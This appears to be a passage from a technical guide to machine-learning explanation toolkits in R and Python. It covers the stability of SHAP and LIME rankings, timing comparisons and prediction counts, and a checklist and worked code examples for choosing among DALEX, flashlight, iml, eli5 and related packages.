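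The SHAP values barely changed between runs, so measuring the distance between two sets of values made the explanations look stable. But a tiny change is enough to reorder variables whose contributions are nearly equal. Confident predictions were not reliably less prone to this reordering. Summarising the background data by cluster centres made the runs agree, but the top variables often differed from those found with the full background.

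LIME rankings also vary with the random seed. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reports a rank agreement of 0.944 between two LIME runs with different seeds. Rank correlation gives the top positions no special weight, so it can stay high when the leading variables change places. With seven variables, swapping the first and second still leaves a correlation of 0.96. A stability check should therefore look at the leading variables as well as the whole ranking.

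This code explains 20 Titanic passengers five times, with a new background each time:

```r
one_run <- function(seed) {
  set.seed(seed)
  background <- x_test[sample(nrow(x_test), 100), ]
  k <- kernelshap::kernelshap(forest, X = x_test[1:20, ],
         pred_fun = p_survived, bg_X = background, verbose = FALSE)
  abs(k$S)
}
runs <- lapply(1:5, one_run)

# first passenger, seeds 1 and 2: agreement of the whole ranking
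cor(runs[[1]][1, ], runs[[2]][1, ], method = "spearman")

# share of passengers whose leading variable is the same in all five runs
tops <- sapply(runs, max.col, ties.method = "first")
mean(apply(tops, 1, function(v) all(v == v[1])))
```

If the leading variable changes for many passengers, the analyst can use a larger background. Random error usually falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many rows. The same check works for permutation importance, where more shuffles and more test rows reduce the error. Hwang and colleagues advise reporting the spread over several runs instead of the result of a single run.

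Recomputing explanations with new seeds captures only part of the uncertainty. On the smaller datasets in that study, retraining the model usually changed the explanations more than redrawing the background sample did. With a few hundred rows, training the model several times is also worthwhile.

This check is also useful before comparing two methods. If LIME's results vary as much between runs as they differ from SHAP's, the difference between the methods may be noise.

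### Timings from 2020–21

Maksymiuk and colleagues timed three packages on a standard laptop, with a ranger forest and the 2,207 people in the Titanic data. The times are in seconds:

| | DALEX | flashlight | iml |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, 10 shuffles | 4.59 | 5.64 | 8.86 |
| Shapley values for one person, 50 orders | 10.23 | 7.11 | 0.33 |
| Individual profile for one person, 101 grid points | 0.05 | 0.03 | 10.02 |
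| Partial dependence, 101 grid points | 2.99 | 3.18 | 11.28 |

Most of the large gaps in run time come from the number of predictions. For the Shapley values, DALEX and flashlight averaged over 50 background rows at each step, so seven variables and 50 orders took 7 × 50 × 50 = 17,500 predictions. iml used one random row per order and made two predictions per variable, so it needed only 7 × 50 × 2 = 700. DALEX also spent time storing the results of each order for its boxplots.

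iml's saving has a price, because each draw depends on which row came up. For size in the large central flat, the typical error is about 0.14 after 50 orders in DALEX and 0.79 after 50 draws in iml. On the Titanic, iml could take 25 times as many draws for the number of predictions DALEX made, which would cut its own error to a fifth.

For the individual profile, the positions are reversed, because iml calculates a curve for every row.

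These timings are old and, according to the survey, not a final comparison of speed. The survey's code left DALEX's row limit for importance at the default, now 1,000 rows, while iml and flashlight shuffled all 2,207. Timings also depend heavily on settings. When the survey timed each package's own sample code, importance took a median of 42.3 seconds in iml, 6.01 in DALEX and 7.44 in flashlight.

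iml's slowness on importance has a more recent confirmation. Burk and colleagues timed 50 shuffles of 5,000 rows with 5, 10 and 20 variables. fippy was the slowest package and iml came next, while vip took only slightly longer than xplainfi. They used a linear model, which predicts almost instantly, so the test measured the packages' own overhead. With a slow model, most of the time goes on predictions and the choice of package matters less.

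### Estimating the time for a new model

An analyst can estimate the running time by counting predictions and dividing by the number of rows the model predicts per second. In the table, n is the number of rows explained, p the number of variables and N the number of background rows. The worked example has 10,000 rows, 20 variables and a model that predicts 20,000 rows per second.

| Method | Predictions | Settings | Count | Time |
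|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, B shuffles | n(pB + 1) | B = 10 | 2.01 million | 100 s |
| Partial dependence, all variables, G grid points | npG | G = 20 | 4 million | 200 s |
| ALE, all variables | 2np | | 400,000 | 20 s |
| Friedman's H, one pair | up to 2n² | | 200 million | 2.8 hours |
| Break-down in DALEX, one case | about 2Np | N = 200 | 8,000 | 0.4 s |
| Shapley values, one case, K orders | NpK | N = 200, K = 25 | 100,000 | 5 s |
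| Shapley values in iml, one case, K draws | 2pK | K = 100 | 4,000 | 0.2 s |
| Kernel SHAP, one case, M sets of variables | NM | N = 200, M = 2,000 | 400,000 | 20 s |
| LIME, one case, M variations | M | M = 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 s |
| SAGE, K orders | nN(pK + 1) | N = 100, K = 100 | 2 billion | 28 hours |

ALE is much faster to compute than partial dependence because each row needs only two predictions per variable, however many intervals the curve has. Packages that build ALE from full individual profiles lose this advantage. Refitting doesn't fit the table because it spends most of its time training p extra models, 20 in this case.

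Methods that explain one case at a time can be slow when the analyst wants to explain many cases. At 5 seconds each, Shapley values for 1,000 people take 83 minutes. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 cases with up to 1,024 sets of variables and 100 background rows, which required up to 922 million predictions. One run took about 24 hours on a data-centre GPU, and their stability check needed five runs.

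The model's speed is easy to measure:

```r
seconds <- system.time(p_survived(forest, x_test))["elapsed"]
nrow(x_test) / seconds    # rows per second
```

If the prediction is too fast to time, repeating the rows with `x_test[rep(1:nrow(x_test), 100), ]` gives a usable figure. The estimate is usually too low for methods that send the model many small batches, because every call has a fixed overhead. By the counts above, flashlight handled about 28,000 rows per second in the survey's importance run but only about 2,500 in its Shapley run, probably because the batches were small. Timing the method on one variable or one person and scaling up accounts for this overhead.

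When the estimated running time is too long, using fewer rows is normally the best way to reduce it. Using 1,000 of the 10,000 rows makes permutation importance ten times faster, but its random error about three times larger. The same cut makes Friedman's H 100 times faster, reducing 2.8 hours to 100 seconds.

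## Choosing a toolkit

The choice depends mostly on the model, the data and who will read the results. The first two questions below often leave only two or three candidates, and the last two can still rule out an otherwise suitable package.

1. **Which language do the model and the team use?** R users can choose among DALEX, flashlight and iml. Python users can choose among dalex, eli5 and general packages such as scikit-learn and shap. The simplest choice is the language in which the model already makes predictions. DALEX can cross over, because DALEXtra loads Python models into R, but the team then has to maintain a matching Python environment.

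2. **Are the data tabular or text?** eli5 highlights the words behind a prediction, which none of the others does, but it draws no effect curves or residual plots. For tables, the other packages offer more. If a table has one free-text column, DALEX may still be enough. With the text processing inside the prediction function, shuffling that column gives one importance score for the whole text.

3. **Do the rows carry weights?** flashlight applies weights in every method. Python's dalex uses them only in importance, and iml not at all. Choosing flashlight means giving up DALEX's dashboards and its diagnostics for single predictions. If the model's loss and mean prediction barely change when the analyst applies the weights, any package will probably do.

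4. **Does the team need residual diagnostics?** DALEX with auditor offers the most, and R's DALEX is the only toolkit that checks the errors around a single prediction. flashlight covers less, but its averages by group suit yes/no outcomes. Anyone who picks iml or eli5 needs another tool for this step.

5. **Are the variables strongly correlated?** Every toolkit except eli5 draws ALE curves, and iml does so by default. None of them calculates conditional importance. DALEX and iml can shuffle related columns together, which is often enough. For separate scores, R users need xplainfi, which accepts only mlr3 models and draws no charts.

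6. **Will the analysis compare several models?** DALEX and flashlight put them in one chart, while iml and eli5 users have to join the results by hand. DALEX accepts models from more frameworks. flashlight makes it easier to apply the same data and loss to every model.

7. **Who will read the output?** Readers who don't write code may prefer a dashboard, which favours DALEX with modelStudio, or dalex with Arena. The price is computing time: in the survey by Maksymiuk and colleagues, one modelStudio report on the Titanic data took 183 seconds. flashlight has no dashboard, but Michael's and Christian's Blog's *Let the flashlight shine with plotly* explains that one call to `ggplotly()` makes almost any of its charts interactive. eli5's JSON output suits developers who are building their own web page.

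8. **Which licences and versions can the project accept?** For software that a company ships to customers, the MIT terms of iml and eli5 are easier to meet than the GPL. A company that has to approve every package may also care that DALEX 2.5.3 brings 31 others with it, according to Biecek's package page. In Python, dalex rules out pandas 3.

9. **Is the package maintained?** DALEX, dalex and flashlight are safer for new work than iml or eli5. The place to check is the package archive, since documentation can lag behind. ELI5's *Changelog* in the online documentation stops at version 0.11.0 from January 2021, which makes the package look abandoned, but PyPI has five later releases.

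### Five cases

**An insurer using R and exposure weights.** Exposure is the share of a year for which a policy was in force. Suppose two policies ran for a full year without a claim, and a third ran for one month and had one claim. The third has a rate of 12 claims per year, so the plain average of the three rates is 4. The exposure-weighted average is one claim in 2.08 years of cover, or 0.48 per year. A chart without weights would therefore misstate the portfolio's claim rate.

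The insurer should choose flashlight:

```r
policies$frequency <- policies$claims / policies$exposure
claims_fl <- flashlight::flashlight(
  model = claims_model, data = policies, y = "frequency", w = "exposure",
  label = "claims", predict_function = claims_per_year,
  metrics = list(deviance = MetricsWeighted::deviance_poisson))
plot(flashlight::light_effects(claims_fl, v = "driver_age"), use = "all")
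```

Poisson deviance is a common loss for claim counts. The function `claims_per_year` must return the rate for a full year of cover. If a claims model multiplies its prediction by the exposure, the function has to set exposure to 1 first, or exposure will affect the results twice.

The hstats package is a good second choice, as it also accepts weights and measures interactions much faster. An insurer whose tariff is a simple formula can use it to find the pairs of variables that the formula should treat jointly. To explain one customer's premium with Shapley values, the insurer can use kernelshap, which accepts weights for its background data. The insurer loses DALEX's comparison with similar cases, but this matters less for a portfolio than for a single decision.

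**A scikit-learn text classifier.** eli5 is the choice for this case because it explains both the whole classifier and single documents in terms of words. According to its release notes, version 0.14.0 was the first to support scikit-learn 1.6, so older versions may fail with a current version of scikit-learn.

eli5 doesn't show where the classifier errs. scikit-learn itself can fill that gap with a confusion matrix, and its `GroupKFold` makes the split by author that Korobov proposed. The team gives up little else, since effect curves for thousands of word counts would be of no use to anyone.

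There is a risk that some later version of scikit-learn will break eli5. For a linear classifier the fallback is short. These lines print the ten words with the largest coefficients for class number `k`:

```python
words = vectorizer.get_feature_names_out()
top = classifier.coef_[k].argsort()[-10:][::-1]
words[top]
```

**A Python boosting model against an R regression.** DALEX exists in both languages, but a chart can only combine results from one session, so one of the models has to move. The team should bring the Python model into R with DALEXtra:

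```r
boosting <- DALEXtra::explain_scikitlearn("boosting.pkl",
  yml = "environment.yml", data = test_x, y = test_y, label = "boosting")
regression <- DALEX::explain(fit, data = test_x, y = test_y,
  label = "regression")

rmse <- DALEX::loss_root_mean_square
plot(DALEX::model_parts(boosting, loss_function = rmse),
     DALEX::model_parts(regression, loss_function = rmse))
```

The pickle file should hold the whole scikit-learn pipeline, including the step that turns categories into numbers. If it holds only the boosting model, the R code has to supply the encoded columns, and "district" is then one variable in the regression but several in the boosting model. Comparing predictions for the same five rows in both languages shows whether the transfer worked.

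In R-bloggers' example with models from Python, R and Java, the average curves for age looked alike in the charts except at very low ages, where a catboost model predicted higher values than a gbm model. This suggests comparing the models' errors at those ages.

If the Python environment can't be rebuilt, a short Python function can reproduce the regression from its coefficients, and dalex can then explain both models. Reproducing it is harder if the regression contains splines or many interactions.

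**A scientist with correlated predictors who needs confidence intervals.** None of the general toolkits offers this, so the scientist needs xplainfi. Its test for conditional importance gives an interval for each variable:

```r
library(mlr3learners)
library(xplainfi)

cfi <- CFI$new(task = task, learner = lrn("regr.ranger"),
  measure = msr("regr.mse"), resampling = rsmp("holdout"),
  sampler = KnockoffGaussianSampler$new(task), n_repeats = 1)
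cfi$compute()
cfi$importance(ci_method = "cpi", alternative = "two.sided",
               test = "t", p_adjust = "BH")
```

In the simulation by Burk and colleagues described earlier, the lower confidence bound on importance was 2.89 for x1, which drives the outcome, and −0.0007 for its irrelevant neighbour x2, whose importance could therefore be zero. If some variables are categorical, `ConditionalARFSampler` can replace the sampler in this code.

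Testing many variables also produces false alarms. With 20 irrelevant variables and independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64%. The option `p_adjust = "BH"` limits the expected share of false findings among the variables declared important, which suits exploration. The Holm and Bonferroni corrections limit the chance of any false finding, which suits confirmatory studies. Only the Bonferroni option also widens the intervals. With the others, a variable can have an interval that excludes zero and an adjusted p-value above 0.05.

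These intervals describe one fitted model. The Nadeau–Bengio correction, which also accounts for variation from retraining, is still experimental for conditional importance. Scientists making claims about the outcome itself should consider vimp.

The scientist gives up charts and has to train the model in mlr3, even if a good tidymodels model already exists. DALEX is a sensible second package because it connects to mlr3 through DALEXtra and can supply the ALE curves and residual plots.

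**A team with existing iml code** should keep that code but stop building on it. Version 0.11.4 still works, and a rewrite would change published numbers without making them more accurate. The default importance scores would change from ratios to losses, and the ALE curves could order categories differently. Recording the exact package versions, for example with the R package renv, protects old reports from later changes.

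For residuals, the team can add DALEX now. The function it wrote for iml's `predict.function` normally works unchanged as DALEX's `predict_function`, so the second wrapper takes a minute. New projects can then start in DALEX, or in flashlight if they have weights. One reason to keep iml longer is the counterfactuals package, which imports it, according to Molnar and colleagues' CRAN page. The team can wait to migrate until iml first fails on a new version of R or of a modelling library, and having DALEX in place will make that migration much less urgent.

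### One broad toolkit or several specialised packages

A broad toolkit saves work because the analyst describes the model only once. Every chart then uses the same rows, prediction function and label, and the analyst has only one place to look for mistakes in how the model is connected to the toolkit. The analyst also has only one changelog to follow. The charts share a design, which helps readers who see many of them. The toolkit also puts residual plots next to the explanations, so the analyst doesn't have to decide separately to check the errors.

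Specialised packages tend to be faster. *Interactions* (2023), a post on Michael's and Christian's Blog, compares hstats with the three R toolkits on an xgboost model of Miami house prices. Permutation importance with ten shuffles of about 2,700 rows took 0.15 seconds in hstats, 0.59 in DALEX, 1.34 in flashlight and 1.63 in iml. These differences are too small to justify changing packages, but those for Friedman's H are larger. On only 500 rows, calculating it for every variable took 90 seconds in iml and 12 in flashlight, while hstats calculated the same statistics and the pairwise ones in 3. With 5,000 rows, hstats would take minutes and iml hours.

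Mayer, who ran this test, wrote both flashlight and hstats, so the result favours his newer package over his older one and his competitors' packages. He ran it on one Windows laptop and switched off the shortcut that iml normally uses for H, to make the results comparable. Every package that calculated a given statistic got the same value. The results correctly showed interactions only between latitude and longitude, the only variables he had allowed to interact when training the model. The hstats project page mentions a plan for flashlight to use hstats internally, but the notes for flashlight 1.0.0 don't list this change.

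Specialized packages also offer newer methods, such as the conditional importance in xplainfi and the standard errors in kernelshap. A developer who maintains only one method can improve it without disrupting others.

The two approaches are becoming easier to combine. DALEX now installs kernelshap and calls it, and flashlight sends its users there. R-universe describes hstats as working directly on DALEX explainers. It also describes shapviz, a package that only draws charts, from Shapley values that DALEX, kernelshap or several other packages have calculated. With the Titanic objects from earlier, adding both takes a few lines:

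```r
h <- hstats::hstats(in_dalex)
plot(h)

k <- kernelshap::kernelshap(forest, X = x_test[1:200, ],
  pred_fun = p_survived, bg_X = x_test[sample(nrow(x_test), 200), ])
s <- shapviz::shapviz(k)
shapviz::sv_importance(s)               # average size of contributions
shapviz::sv_dependence(s, v = "age")    # contribution of age against age
shapviz::sv_waterfall(s, row_id = 1)    # one person's prediction
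```

For most projects, a broad toolkit is the better starting point, with specialised packages added for questions it handles badly or slowly. The exceptions are projects with one narrow question, such as computing Shapley values for 100,000 predictions from a tree model, where treeshap and shapviz are the better choice. treeshap computes the values directly from the tree structure, and Maksymiuk and colleagues called it the fastest implementation in R.

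### How a choice goes wrong

A toolkit's popularity doesn't show whether it is maintained or has the features a user needs. In March 2021, according to the survey by Maksymiuk and colleagues, skater had 973 stars on GitHub and DALEX had 796, although skater's last release was two and a half years old. iml had about 126,000 downloads from CRAN, more than DALEX's 100,000, but has since stopped growing. The most downloaded R package in the survey was smbinning, with 275,000, but it explains only one kind of scoring model. flashlight had nine stars but was the only one with case weights.

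Download counts also include packages installed as dependencies of others. R-universe lists 7,100 recent downloads for kernelshap and 5,800 for DALEX, but installing DALEX also installs kernelshap. People who choose a toolkit by download counts usually run into trouble halfway through the project, when they start duplicating rows to imitate weights or copying results into a spreadsheet to plot two models in one chart.

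Side-by-side charts on different scales can make packages seem to disagree. For example, shuffling size in the four flats can produce a score of 8.06 in DALEX and 65 in iml. Probabilities and log-odds cause the same confusion. Contributions for a Titanic passenger that add up to 2.3 can't be probabilities, even if the axis is labelled that way. One check is whether the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average on the labelled scale.

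When comparing importance charts, the analyst can add a column that the model ignores, if the prediction function accepts extra columns. That column's bar shows where "no importance" falls in each chart. Using the same prediction function and the same named loss in every package prevents most problems with these comparisons.

The dalex package's dependency on the charting library plotly can block upgrades to either one. Version 1.7.2 of dalex, released on 12 February 2025, limited plotly to versions below 6, while version 1.8.0, released on 20 January 2026, requires plotly 6 or later. For eleven months, a project that needed plotly 6 could not install a compatible dalex. A project that still needs plotly 5 cannot upgrade beyond dalex 1.7.2.

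The conflict between dalex and pandas 3 may not produce an error during installation. Only dalex 1.8.0 excludes pandas 3, so in a project that requires pandas 3, Python's installer can choose an older dalex release without that restriction. The first sign of the problem is then a failed import or a chart that no longer draws. Printing `dx.__version__` shows which release is in use.

eli5 users had a similar wait. scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* page dates release 1.6.1 to January 2025, and eli5 supported the 1.6 series only from 26 March. Keeping the explanation software in its own environment, with the same modelling library as the production system, lets the rest of the project upgrade freely.

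One mistake is to explain a model without checking its residuals. The resulting report has charts but no loss or observed values, which happens most easily with iml and eli5. People usually discover the mistake when someone acts on the predictions, for example when a buyer keeps losing bids on small flats. Comparing mean predictions with mean outcomes by flat size takes one line of code and would have revealed the problem before anyone chose a toolkit.
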